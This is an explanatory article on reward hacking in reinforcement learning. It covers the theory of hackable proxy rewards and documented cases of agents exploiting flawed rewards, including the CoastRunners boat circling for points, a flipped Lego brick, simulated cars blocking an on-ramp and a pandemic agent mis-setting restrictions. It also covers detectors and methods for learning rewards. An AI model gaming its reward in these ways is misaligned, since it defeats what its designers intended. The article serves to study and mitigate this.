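Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* for a given set of policies if they rank at least one pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. Their main theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the set of policies contains an open set. The second assumption roughly means that the set includes some policy along with every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. Under these assumptions, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return.

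Any useful but imperfect proxy is therefore hackable. This holds even if we consider only good policies, because the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best return contains an open set, however small the margin. The set of almost deterministic policies also contains an open set, so the result holds there too.

The geometry explains why. If every combination of state and action counts as a feature, the feature totals record how often the agent does each thing in each state. Small adjustments to a policy can shift these totals in every direction the environment permits, including one that the two rewards value oppositely. (Rewards that differ only in scale or by a potential-based term rank policies identically, so the theorem doesn't count them as different.)

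The theorem's proof doesn't cover continuous states, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also leaves them to future work. For a weighted sum of features, however, the argument requires only that the agent can reach every point in some small region of feature totals. The cart meets this condition because it can trade time against v² in endless combinations by varying its speed along the corridor.

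Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies identically nor makes them all equal. We can find one by gradually turning the true reward towards its opposite until two policies are about to swap places. At that point they tie, so the reward no longer distinguishes them, but it has not reversed any ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward ranks the policies in one fixed order, reverses that order or ties them all.

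The cleaning robot's proxy was harmless because of this exception, since there are only eight ways to choose which rooms to clean. If the robot can also choose at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. The proxy, which ignores the kitchen, gives them 1 and 0.9 points, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

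A designer choosing among a dozen finished controllers has a finite set of policies, so a simplified reward function might be safe from hacking. But someone training a controller for continuous states normally has infinitely many policies to consider, even counting only the deterministic ones.

### Possible, likely and severe

The theorem shows that a badly ranked pair of policies exists. It doesn't show whether an agent will ever move from one policy to the other, or how much true reward would be lost if it did. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts pairs where the policy with the low proxy return is excellent under the true reward. They consider these pairs much less worrying because an agent learning to wash dishes, for example, is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

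Even so, they conclude that rewards learned from people are almost certainly hackable and therefore can't be safely optimised. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. The cart with the limited motor has a hackable reward, but fully optimising that reward takes the cart to 5 metres per second, which is exactly right. During training, the cart might go from a steady 4 metres per second to the uneven trip, losing one point of true reward, before it reaches the optimum and gains two.

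In other tasks, a policy can fail completely and still earn almost the same proxy reward as one that does the job. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* also compared two hand-written policies over 20 random layouts of the gridworld where a robot could cover dirt with a rug. The policy that didn't hide dirt averaged 23.9 on the sensor and delivered 3.6 units of dirt, while the one that hid all of it averaged 24.0 and delivered none.

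Karwowski and colleagues tried to measure how often optimisation goes wrong. They generated small tasks with finitely many states, drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random, and optimised the proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell. Real designers don't draw rewards at random, so this figure doesn't carry over to their work, but it shows that a wrong reward often causes no such fall.

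Karwowski and colleagues' explanation of why the true return falls also fits the cart. An agent that starts with wasteful behaviour can improve on everything at once. For example, a cart that alternates between fast and slow can reduce both time and v² by evening out its speed. Once its speed is constant, it can reduce time only by increasing v², so whether going faster is an improvement depends on the weights. If a designer knows an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, Karwowski and colleagues can calculate when to stop training so that the true return never falls. This worked in all their experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task.

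### Comparing with a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a definition that excludes harmless reversals. It starts from a *reference policy*, such as the way people ordinarily drive. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

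The correlation requirement excludes absurd cases, such as the exact opposite of the true reward. Maximising that would do harm, but nobody would call it a proxy. The comparison with the reference policy also excludes results that are merely mediocre.

Whether a new policy counts as a hack then depends on the reference policy. If the cart used to drive at 4 metres per second, its true return was −41, so a new policy of driving at 10 metres per second, which returns −50, is a hack. If it used to drive at 2, its true return was −58 and the same new policy is an improvement. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects that falling below a good reference policy needn't be harmful, and that a single reference point can't separate a slight loss from a huge one. One of the reference points it uses is what would happen with no agent. At 10 metres per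 second, the cart earns 10 points more than no cart would if a delivery is truly worth 60 points, but 5 fewer if a delivery is worth 45.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour, which is also why a proxy that correlates well with the true reward can fail. Suppose the cart spends half its time waiting between jobs, when both rewards are zero, a quarter driving at 4 metres per second, and a quarter driving at 5. The written and true rewards, compared second by second, then have a correlation of 0.996, almost entirely because of the difference between driving and waiting. This correlation is no evidence about how the rewards compare at 10 metres per second, because the cart has never driven faster than 5. Optimisation takes the cart to 10 because the written reward is higher there.

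Reward hacking also occurred when Pan and colleagues' on-ramp traffic task was reused in a later study. Higher average speeds went with shorter journeys as long as cars drove much as people do. The trained cars broke this link by blocking the ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved how far a correlation can be trusted. Let r be the correlation, and measure gains in average reward per step over the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then:

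true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)D))

Here D, the *chi-squared divergence*, measures how differently the new and reference policies divide their time among states and actions. It is zero when there is no difference. If the correlation is 0.9 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.63 when D is 1. When D is 10, the lower bound is −0.42, so a loss is possible. If the new policy does anything the reference policy never does, as the cart does at 10 metres per second, there is no guarantee.

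This suggests training with a penalty that grows with D. In the traffic task, the reference policy had a true return of about −2,280, and optimising the proxy alone lowered it to −57,380. With the penalty, the return was −1,150, close to the −930 of an agent trained on the true reward. The penalised results here are for the best of several penalty strengths, which would be hard to identify without measuring the true reward. The penalty also rules out large improvements, because it keeps the agent close to the reference policy. In a simulated pandemic, the best penalised policy scored −10.2, compared with −12.3 for the reference policy and −2.7 for an agent trained on the true reward.

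## Experiments in which agents exploited wrong rewards

### A boat race and a block

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, using the game's score as the reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the score doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

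The points for targets were the faulty term in the reward. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) classify them as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which can happen when a shaping reward isn't potential-based. Dharna and colleagues add that the track was partly to blame. The agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different positions or there had been no lagoon, so the same reward might have worked well on another course.

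In the other case, the fault was in a single feature. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) worked on training a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on another brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earned reward for the height of the red brick's underside while the arm wasn't touching the brick, and it flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. If the bricks are equally tall and we ignore the studs, the underside of a flipped brick is as high above the table as the underside of a stacked one. The feature therefore has the same value in both cases, and flipping is much easier.

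Changing the weight on the height could not have fixed this. Krakovna and colleagues list two features that would have helped, whether the brick's top is above its underside and whether its underside lines up with the top of the blue brick.

### Simulated robots

Dharna and colleagues' collection, from August 2026, contains 26 accounts of AI systems doing something unexpected, 16 of them newly documented. They picked the accounts for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often rewards fail. In one account, a simulated humanoid is supposed to walk. The standard version of the task ends a run when the humanoid's torso drops too low. In 2024, Batra and colleagues removed that rule while searching for as many different ways of walking as possible. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to slide forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching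 the ground.

A reward for forward speed doesn't distinguish sliding from walking. This normally doesn't matter, because the rule for ending a run prevents sliding. A designer who changes such a rule may therefore have to change the reward too.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) reports two less dramatic faults in a weighted-sum reward for another simulated humanoid. One term rewarded the robot for matching a commanded velocity, using exp(−error²/σ²) with σ set to 0.5 metres per second. When the command was to stand still, the robot crept forward every time. At 0.2 metres per second, it would still earn 85% of the maximum for this term.

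The reward for matching the commanded speed is almost flat near zero error, so a small benefit from moving can outweigh it. Bora suggests that stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing. If this is worth 0.5 points per metre per second, a robot creeping at 0.05 metres per second gains 0.025 points and loses only 0.01. Bora added a penalty of 1.5 points per metre per second whenever the command was to stand, which would take 0.075 points from the same robot. The measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

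The second fault was a missing feature. For training on rough ground, Bora removed a penalty on twisting at the waist, because the settings came from a different robot that turns at the hips. The waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit on every step. The problem was not visible in the logs. The robot fell in 2.8% of runs, compared with 5.3% after Bora corrected the reward, and its logged reward was also higher, at 27.4 against 25.7. The fall rates are the better comparison, because the two reward figures come from different reward functions. The twisted robot was steadier, so the twist counts as a failure only because Bora also cared about posture. Bora's final reward function includes a target angle for the waist.

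*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a much larger error, deliberately added to Gymnasium's Ant and modelled on motion-sensor failures in real legged robots. Whenever the total contact force exceeded 400 while the ant was running faster than 3.5 metres per second, the program added ten times the force to the reward. This bonus was more than 4,000 points on a step where running forward might earn 4. An agent trained with the bonus did worse on the original reward than one trained without it. Any agent that found such a large bonus was likely to pursue it, but it first had to discover the right combination of speed and force.

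### Nine wrong rewards in four simulations

The experiments above are all single cases. In 2022, Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote nine wrong rewards for four simulations and compared them. They also wrote the true rewards, so they could train agents on a wrong reward and measure how much true reward the agents earned.

In the traffic simulation, the agent sets the acceleration of some of the cars, and the rest drive roughly as people do. The road is either a highway joined by a ramp or a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one. The pandemic simulation has a population resembling that of Austin, Texas. Each day the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose simulation, the agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth simulation is the Atari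 game *Riverraid*, in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

| Simulation | Error in the proxy | Type of fault | Did true reward fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Weight | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Feature | Yes | Yes |
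| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Feature (too narrow) | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalty on harm to health too small | Weight | No | – |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Feature | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Smooth movement counts too little | Weight | No | – |
| *Riverraid* | Survival without shooting in place of the game's score | Feature | No | – |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Feature | Yes | No |

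Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. The last two columns of the table describe the effect of larger networks. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size, and the agent's behaviour changed at the same point.

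A larger network doesn't always make a more capable agent, so they also strengthened agents in three other ways, each in one simulation:

- **Longer training.** In *Riverraid*, with too little weight on smooth movement, the proxy and true rewards first rose together. With further training, the proxy reward kept rising at the expense of the true reward.
- **Finer actions.** In the traffic simulation, the program rounded each acceleration to a multiple of some step. As the step shrank, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.
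- **Better observations.** In the pandemic simulation, more random testing gave the agent a better picture of the outbreak. Its proxy reward hardly changed, and its true reward tended to fall slightly.

Only the first of these clearly fits the definition of reward hacking. In the other two, the agents lost true reward without gaining much proxy reward. Those results are weaker evidence that the agents exploited the error, but they still count against the hope that a more capable agent will come closer to what the designer meant.

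### The car that stops on the ramp

The clearest abrupt change came from using average speed as a proxy for short commutes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives the weights in a later version of this task. The proxy and true rewards both give acceleration a weight of 1 and the gaps between cars a weight of 0.1. They differ only in the third feature, also weighted 1, which is average speed in the proxy and commute time in the true reward.

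Agents with small networks let the cars on the ramp merge, and agents with larger networks stopped them there. Whether stopping raises the average speed depends on the traffic. With n cars on the highway and one on the ramp, let m be everyone's speed if it merges and u the higher speed of the other n if it stops. Stopping gives the higher average when

nu/(n + 1) > m

With nine cars on the highway, the proxy reward is higher when a car is left behind if merging would slow the nine by more than 10%. This threshold falls as the highway gets busier, reaching 2% with 49 cars.

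Average speed fails as a substitute for commute time because a stopped car lowers the average by the same amount however long it waits, while its passengers' commute gets longer every second. It isn't obvious why only larger networks learned to stop the car, since stopping takes less skill than merging.

A designer who tested only small networks would have seen cars merging and had no reason to expect a change. Pan and colleagues therefore asked whether a program could spot the bad policies without access to the true reward. One of the researchers labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic, leaving out ambiguous ones. Three simple detectors compared each policy's choices with those of a trusted policy. A detector's score is how often it rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. One detector scored 88.9% for a wrong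 weight in the bottleneck but 45.2% in the pandemic simulation. Another scored 88.1% in the pandemic simulation but 57.1% when the proxy measured speed only near the merge. All three scored below 60% on at least one task, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which to trust.

### Whose reward is the true one?

For the traffic proxy, hardly anyone would defend the agent's behaviour. The pandemic and glucose results are more debatable.

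When the proxy left out political cost, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier. This kept intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, which many people might call good policy. The strategy did badly under the true reward because that reward includes the political cost of imposing restrictions while few people are visibly ill. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes a version in which political cost has a weight of 10, the same as infections. Someone who gave political cost a much smaller weight might not consider the strategy a failure.

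In the glucose simulation, Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the expected cost to a patient who can't easily afford treatment, with an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. The proxy was a medical measure of risk. One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose.

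Laidlaw and colleagues later swapped the two, making health the true reward and putting the cost of insulin in the proxy. Optimising the proxy then lowered the true return to about −599,000, compared with −72,600 for their reference policy. Health and cost conflict in both versions of the simulation, so whether an agent has failed depends on which of them the researchers treat as the true reward. The swapped version is easier to accept as a failure, because few people would want a program to save money on insulin by letting a patient get ill.

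### The proxies that did no harm

In *Riverraid*, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's score as the true reward. Players normally score by destroying enemies, which this proxy discouraged. Agents with larger networks still scored higher while shooting less often, because they steered better, survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, which let them survive without shooting or going anywhere. The table doesn't count this against the reward because the fault was in the simulator.

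The other three harmless proxies gave too little weight to acceleration, to health or to smooth movement. A weight can be wrong without changing behaviour much, as with the delivery cart, where an error of a factor of two reduced the return by only 6%. "Harmless" here means only that the true reward didn't fall as the networks grew. An agent trained on the true reward might still have done better.

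Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true returns over 30 runs of a policy. Pairs with a very high correlation showed no reward hacking. The only negatively correlated pair, average speed and commute time on the highway with the ramp, showed the most. Agents also exploited several proxies whose correlation with the true reward was lower but still clearly positive.

### Are wrong features worse than wrong weights?

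In the table, a wrong weight lowered true reward in one of four cases, and a wrong or too narrow feature did so in four of five. Nine cases are too few to conclude that designers should worry more about features. If the type of fault made no difference and the five harmful results fell at random among the nine proxies, the four proxies with wrong weights would have at most one of them a sixth of the time.

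Pan and colleagues also chose how wrong each proxy would be. A weight can be off by 10% or by a factor of 1,000, and the larger error is more likely to do harm. Wrong weights and missing features also overlap, because leaving out a feature is the same as giving it a weight of 0. If the pandemic proxy had given political cost a weight of 0.001, the agent would probably have behaved much the same, but the failure would have counted as a wrong weight rather than a missing feature.

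Whether a proxy reward does harm may depend as much on the simulation as on the fault in the reward. Three of the four traffic proxies did harm, but neither of the *Riverraid* proxies did. Each simulation had too few proxies to separate the two influences.

The table's results also depend on how the researchers strengthened the agents. The table lists the *Riverraid* proxy with too little weight on smooth movement as harmless because larger networks did no worse, but longer training on such a proxy lowered the true reward. If this counts as harm, two of the four proxies with wrong weights were harmful, and a split at least that uneven across the table would arise by chance about 40% of the time.

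The labels for the detector test give the opposite ranking. They mark 16 of 22 policies (73%) as problematic in the two tasks with wrong weights, compared with 22 of 52 (42%) in the three tasks with wrong features. These shares are no better as a measure of danger, because the researcher labelled each policy by comparing it with others and dropped the unclear cases. But they show how easily the ranking changes with the method of counting.

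### Later work with the same simulations

Other groups have seen some of the original failures again while using these simulations to test remedies for reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with five random seeds for each proxy. In the pandemic simulation, agents trained on a proxy that left out political cost had a median true return of −29.6, well below the −12.3 of their reference policy. In the traffic simulation, agents again blocked the ramp.

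*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes the same behaviour on the highway. Its pandemic agent kept restrictions high even when infection rates were low, which is harder to defend than the early but brief restrictions in the 2022 study.

These experiments make it very unlikely that the failures were accidents of one training run. However, they provide little evidence about how often wrong rewards do harm, because researchers testing a remedy choose proxies known to fail, not the harmless traffic and pandemic weights. The later studies also compare remedies rather than agents of different sizes, so the evidence for abrupt changes still comes mainly from 2022.

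Language models can also be used to strengthen the optimiser. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the code for a task's states, actions and reward. The model wrote policies as short programs and revised them after seeing how they performed. In the traffic and glucose simulations, its policies earned more reward than those of a standard learning algorithm. In the pandemic simulation, it needed less than a sixtieth as much simulated experience. Such a model might also exploit flaws in the written reward sooner. But its policies in these simulations were explicit rules, so a designer who had rewarded average speed could read the program and find the line that stops cars on the ramp.

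## Learning the weights instead of writing them

In most of these experiments, a person wrote the weights. A program can instead infer them from something easier for people to provide, such as a demonstration, a draft reward or a choice between two runs.

### Learning from demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng point out that people teach a young adult to drive by showing them, which is easier and more natural than explaining the reward function. Researchers call it *inverse reinforcement learning* when a program works out a reward function from behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm assumes that an expert is trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. It has five steps:

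1. Estimate the expert's feature totals from demonstrations.
2. Pick any policy and measure its feature totals.
3. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. Train a new policy on those weights and measure its totals.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

A simpler version replaces the search in step 3 with a subtraction. It keeps a running blend of the policies found so far and subtracts the blend's totals from the expert's to get the next weights. It then mixes in the new policy in whatever proportion brings the blend's totals closest to the expert's.

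Suppose an expert drives the cart down the 100-metre corridor at 5 metres per second. We divide v² by 25 to put the features on a similar scale. The expert's totals are then 20 for time and 20 for speed, and the true weights are both 1. The algorithm is given the totals but not the weights. The cart can travel at 2 to 10 metres per second, and the first policy is to drive at 10.

| Round | Weight on time | Weight on speed | Best speed under these weights (m/s) | Distance between the blend's totals and the expert's |
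|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 10 | 22.4 |
| 1 | −10 | 20 | 2 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2.8 | −1.0 | 10 | 1.8 |

The round 1 weights reward the cart for taking longer, and the round 3 weights reward it for speeding. Neither pair looks like the true weights, but the blend gets closer to the expert with each round.

Getting close to the expert's feature totals is enough because a policy's return depends only on those totals. Under the true weights w*, the expert and a policy π differ in return by w*·(μ(expert) − μ(π)). This difference can't exceed the length of w* times the distance between the two sets of totals. In the example, the limit is 1.41 × 1.8, or about 2.6 points, and the blend loses 2.5. The algorithm can therefore match an expert without recovering the expert's weights.

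The blend chooses a policy at random before each trip. After three rounds, it drives at 4.5 metres per second on 80% of trips, at 10 on 16% and at 2 on 4%. If the cart carries glassware that breaks above 6 metres per second, about one load in six will break, although the expert never broke any. The guarantee weakens as the true reward differs more from a weighted sum of the listed features, and breakage is not one of those features. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that the designer inspect the policies and pick one, since at least one must do nearly as well as the expert. In this example, driving at 4.5 metres per second does so, losing only 0.25 points and breaking nothing.

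Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds their algorithm needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, which is encouraging for continuous tasks, although the theorem assumes finitely many states. Their bound on demonstrations implies that, with 15 features, about 19,000 are enough to be 95% sure that the learned policy's return falls short of the expert's by at most a tenth of the largest possible return. That figure is for the worst case. In their driving simulator, which also had 15 features, one two-minute demonstration was enough.

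One of the researchers demonstrated five styles of driving in that simulator, including a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm imitated all five. The learned weights could be hard to interpret. In one style, the driver stayed off the road on the right and swerved back to hit cars. The learned policy was off the road 73% of the time and in the right lane 27% of the time, but the weights for these two features were almost equal (0.056 and 0.059). Other features, such as the distance to the nearest car, must have accounted for the difference in time.

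With demonstrations, the designer doesn't have to set the weights, but someone still has to list the features and be able to do the task. A person can steer a car but can't easily show a four-legged robot how much torque to apply at each joint. A demonstration can also leave a weight undetermined. For example, an expert would drive at 5 metres per second whether a delivery is worth 41 points or 400.

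### The designer's draft as evidence

A designer who has written a reward function has already revealed something about what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written weights as evidence about the true ones. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward the better it makes the agent behave in the training environment, as judged by the true reward:

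P(written weights | true weights w*) ∝ exp(β w*·μ)

Here μ is the list of feature totals an agent gets in the training environment when it follows the written weights, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each set of weights is the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the true reward as something the designer knows implicitly, so the designer has to recognise good behaviour but needn't be able to write down what makes it good.

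Suppose the weight on time is 1 and the designer considers only two weights for v², 0.04 and 0.16. If 0.04 is right, writing 0.04 gives a return of −40 and writing 0.16 gives −50. If 0.16 is right, writing 0.04 gives −100 and writing 0.16 gives −80. With β = 0.1, the probability that the designer writes 0.04 is 73% if 0.04 is right and 12% if 0.16 is right. If the two weights were equally likely to be right beforehand, seeing the designer write 0.04 raises the probability that it is right from 50% to 86%.

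The designer might also include a feature for time spent on wet floor, give it a weight of 0, and test the cart only in a dry corridor. Any weight on wet floor would have led to the same trips there, so the draft provides no evidence about the right weight, and the program's uncertainty about it does not change. The method can therefore distinguish weights that the designer's tests could have corrected from weights that had no effect in those tests.

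Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer wants it to arrive quickly and stay off the grass, and trains it on a map with only dirt and grass. The test map also has lava, which covers 5% of the cells. A robot that optimizes the written weights directly may drive through the lava. The researchers instead sampled many sets of weights that were plausible given the written weights, and had the robot choose the route whose lowest score across those sets was highest. This robot avoided the lava much more reliably.

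The cart could plan in the same way. At 5 metres per second, it loses 2 points every second, so it loses 6 points on a three-second detour around a wet patch. If even one sampled set of weights subtracts more than 6 points for crossing the patch, the cart takes the detour.

In a harder version, the designer forgot about lava and no feature identified it. The robot observed each cell as 50 numbers, and the researchers fitted the written reward to samples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still avoided lava, because many rewards that penalised lava's unusual readings were equally consistent with the written reward. The robot did worse when software first classified every cell as dirt, grass or target, since the software could mistake lava for the target.

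Inverse reward design can therefore guard against some missing features, as long as something new shows up in the raw measurements. The glassware example would need finer features for speed. If v² is the only one, the same weight applies to slow and fast trips. With a separate feature for each range of speeds, tests around 5 metres per second would leave the weights for higher speeds uncertain, and a cautious cart would avoid those speeds.

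Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot's caution would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. The method also assumes that the draft reward function works reasonably well in training and that designers don't all make the same mistake. In the Hungry Thirsty study, most of the experts made the same mistake of judging states one at a time, and a program that relied on such drafts would make wrong inferences from them.

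In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the program combines them as evidence about the reward the designer intended. The designer might set a delivery bonus of 41 for the 100-metre corridor, but a 150-metre corridor would need a bonus of more than 60, so the two drafts suggest a bonus of more than 60. The designer still has to think of trying a longer corridor.

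### Choosing between two runs

People can often say which of two trips they prefer even if they can't put a number on v². Suppose someone prefers the cart to cross the corridor at 5 metres per second rather than 4. The faster trip takes 20 seconds and has a v² total of 500, while the slower one takes 25 seconds and has a total of 400. The true weights must therefore satisfy

20w₁ + 500w₂ ≤ 25w₁ + 400w₂

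which means that w₁/w₂ is at least 20. On a graph with w₁ on one axis and w₂ on the other, this answer draws a straight line through the origin and rules out everything on one side. With three weights, each answer cuts the space with a flat plane.

If the person also prefers 5 metres per second to 6.25, the ratio is at most 31.25. After two answers, the best speed must be between 4.5 and 5.6. Comparing speeds a and b shows whether the ratio is above or below a × b, so a third question about 4.1 and 6.25 splits the remaining range roughly in half, at 25.6. With true weights of 1 and 0.04, the person prefers the slower trip, which leaves the best speed between 4.5 and 5.1.

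This assumes that people never make mistakes. A common alternative, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability of preferring run A to run B as 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's return minus B's. The returns of the trips at 5 and 4 metres per second differ by 1 point, so someone with these true weights would prefer the trip with the higher return only 73% of the time. Under this model, an answer makes some weights less likely but never rules them out.

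### Selecting features and questions

In August 2026, Shi and Knox published a method for getting from a task description to a weighted sum. The designer first lists measurable outcomes, then draws a diagram of which ones cause which. For the cart, speed might cause wheel wear, which causes maintenance costs. An outcome counts as covered if it is in the reward or if all its direct causes are covered. Including speed would therefore cover wear and maintenance costs too, so the designer wouldn't penalise the same damage twice.

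Each outcome also has a number attached, such as how hard it is to measure, and an algorithm looks for the set with the lowest total that covers everything the designer cares about. It treats the diagram as a network of pipes running from root causes to outcomes, where blocking a pipe adds that quantity's number to the total. The set of features is given by the way of stopping all flow that has the lowest total, which standard algorithms can find quickly.

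However, a feature can cover an outcome in this sense even when no weighted sum of the features can express that outcome. Suppose the diagram lists speed as the only cause of broken glassware. The algorithm could then drop breakage because speed already covers it, although no weight on v² can represent the breaking point at 6 metres per second.

To find the weights, the method asks the designer to compare pairs of hypothetical runs. It chooses each pair so that the answer cuts through the centre of the region of weights that are still possible. The number of questions needed is at most proportional to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of features, R is the size of the initial region and ε is the error the designer will accept. With 14 features, a region of size 1 and an error of 0.01, the bound is about 146 times an unspecified constant, using base-2 logarithms. Unlike trial and error, these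 questions need no training runs.

Shi and Knox report no experiments, and their bound assumes consistent answers. A single wrong answer permanently excludes the true weights. If the person had mistakenly preferred 4 metres per second to 5, the cart could never learn to travel faster than 4.5. It would lose only 0.25 points a trip, and mistakes between two nearly equal runs may often do this little harm. A wrong answer to a question about crashes and delays could lose far more points.

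### Teaching the robot a missing feature

Comparisons can't set the weight of a feature that isn't on the list. Bobu and colleagues let people add a missing feature by guiding a robot arm. To teach the robot to keep a cup away from a laptop, a person holds the arm over the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels safe. The program trains a neural network to output a value that falls steadily along this path. A path with 31 recorded positions contains 465 pairs in which the earlier position should have the higher value, so a few paths provide a lot of data.

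The robot can also detect that a feature is missing. When someone pushes the arm, the program calculates the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to change something else, and the robot asks them to teach it a new feature.

This works only if no existing feature accounts for the correction. If someone holds the cart back at 10 metres per second because the glass is rattling, they are also directly reducing v². The program would raise the weight on v² without prompting anyone about the glass. Later trips would be slower, even with nothing fragile on board.

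In tests with one missing feature, Bobu and colleagues' method recovered the true reward more accurately than a neural network that learned from demonstrations and had to infer the missing feature from 27 raw measurements. The method was still more accurate when 12 non-experts taught the feature by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, while the network learned from an expert's demonstrations on a real arm. It had no reliable advantage when the robot had to learn the whole reward from features taught by non-experts. The researchers partly blame the simulator, because distances in three dimensions are hard to judge on a screen.

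### Features the teacher neglected

A feature on the list can still get the wrong weight because the teacher wasn't paying attention to it. Someone showing how to carry coffee might keep the mug away from a laptop but forget about the person sitting next to it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start from an existing method that sorts features into those the teacher demonstrated well, those the teacher neglected and those that are irrelevant. Their program keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses comparisons that reduce its remaining uncertainty, which is mostly about the neglected features.

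In two simulated kitchen and desk tasks, this way of choosing questions beat the standard one by an average of 13% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in any setup was 30.8%, after four questions. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 people, both the better questions and these explanations improved the learned reward, and they worked best together.

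Focusing on one feature has a drawback because behaviour depends on the ratio between the features' weights. People who look only at the distance to a person reveal nothing about how they would trade it off against closeness to a laptop. In simulations where only one feature had been neglected, the results with explanations improved at first and then got worse. One participant in the study was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

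Merker and colleagues gave participants' robots the correct sorting of features, so the study doesn't show what happens when the sorting is wrong. They acknowledge that sorting errors would carry over into the questions. Their method also needs a list of candidate features. They showed people simulated runs because a real robot would need a safety filter, which would hide the unacceptable behaviour. A reward learned only from acceptable runs tends to overrate runs that people would reject. The same could happen with the glass-carrying cart if people judged only trips below 6 metres per second.

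### Rewards written by language models

GPT-4 seemed to offer a way to avoid writing rewards by hand. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave it a simulator's source code and a short description of the task, and had it write 16 reward functions. Their program trained an agent with each, then gave GPT-4 the best function and a record of how each of its terms had changed during training, and asked for 16 improved versions. Five rounds from each of five fresh starts produced 400 reward functions per task. The final rewards beat those written by the benchmarks' own experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

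But the benchmarks gave Eureka a separate function that scored every trained agent, for example by whether it had completed the task, so Eureka didn't have to work out what people wanted. Ma and colleagues call this function the true reward, which may be too sparse to learn from directly. Eureka found a reward that trained agents to score well on it. The cart's designer would have to write the scoring function first. If it counted deliveries per hour and ignored broken glass, a more thorough search would probably produce a faster cart that broke more glass.

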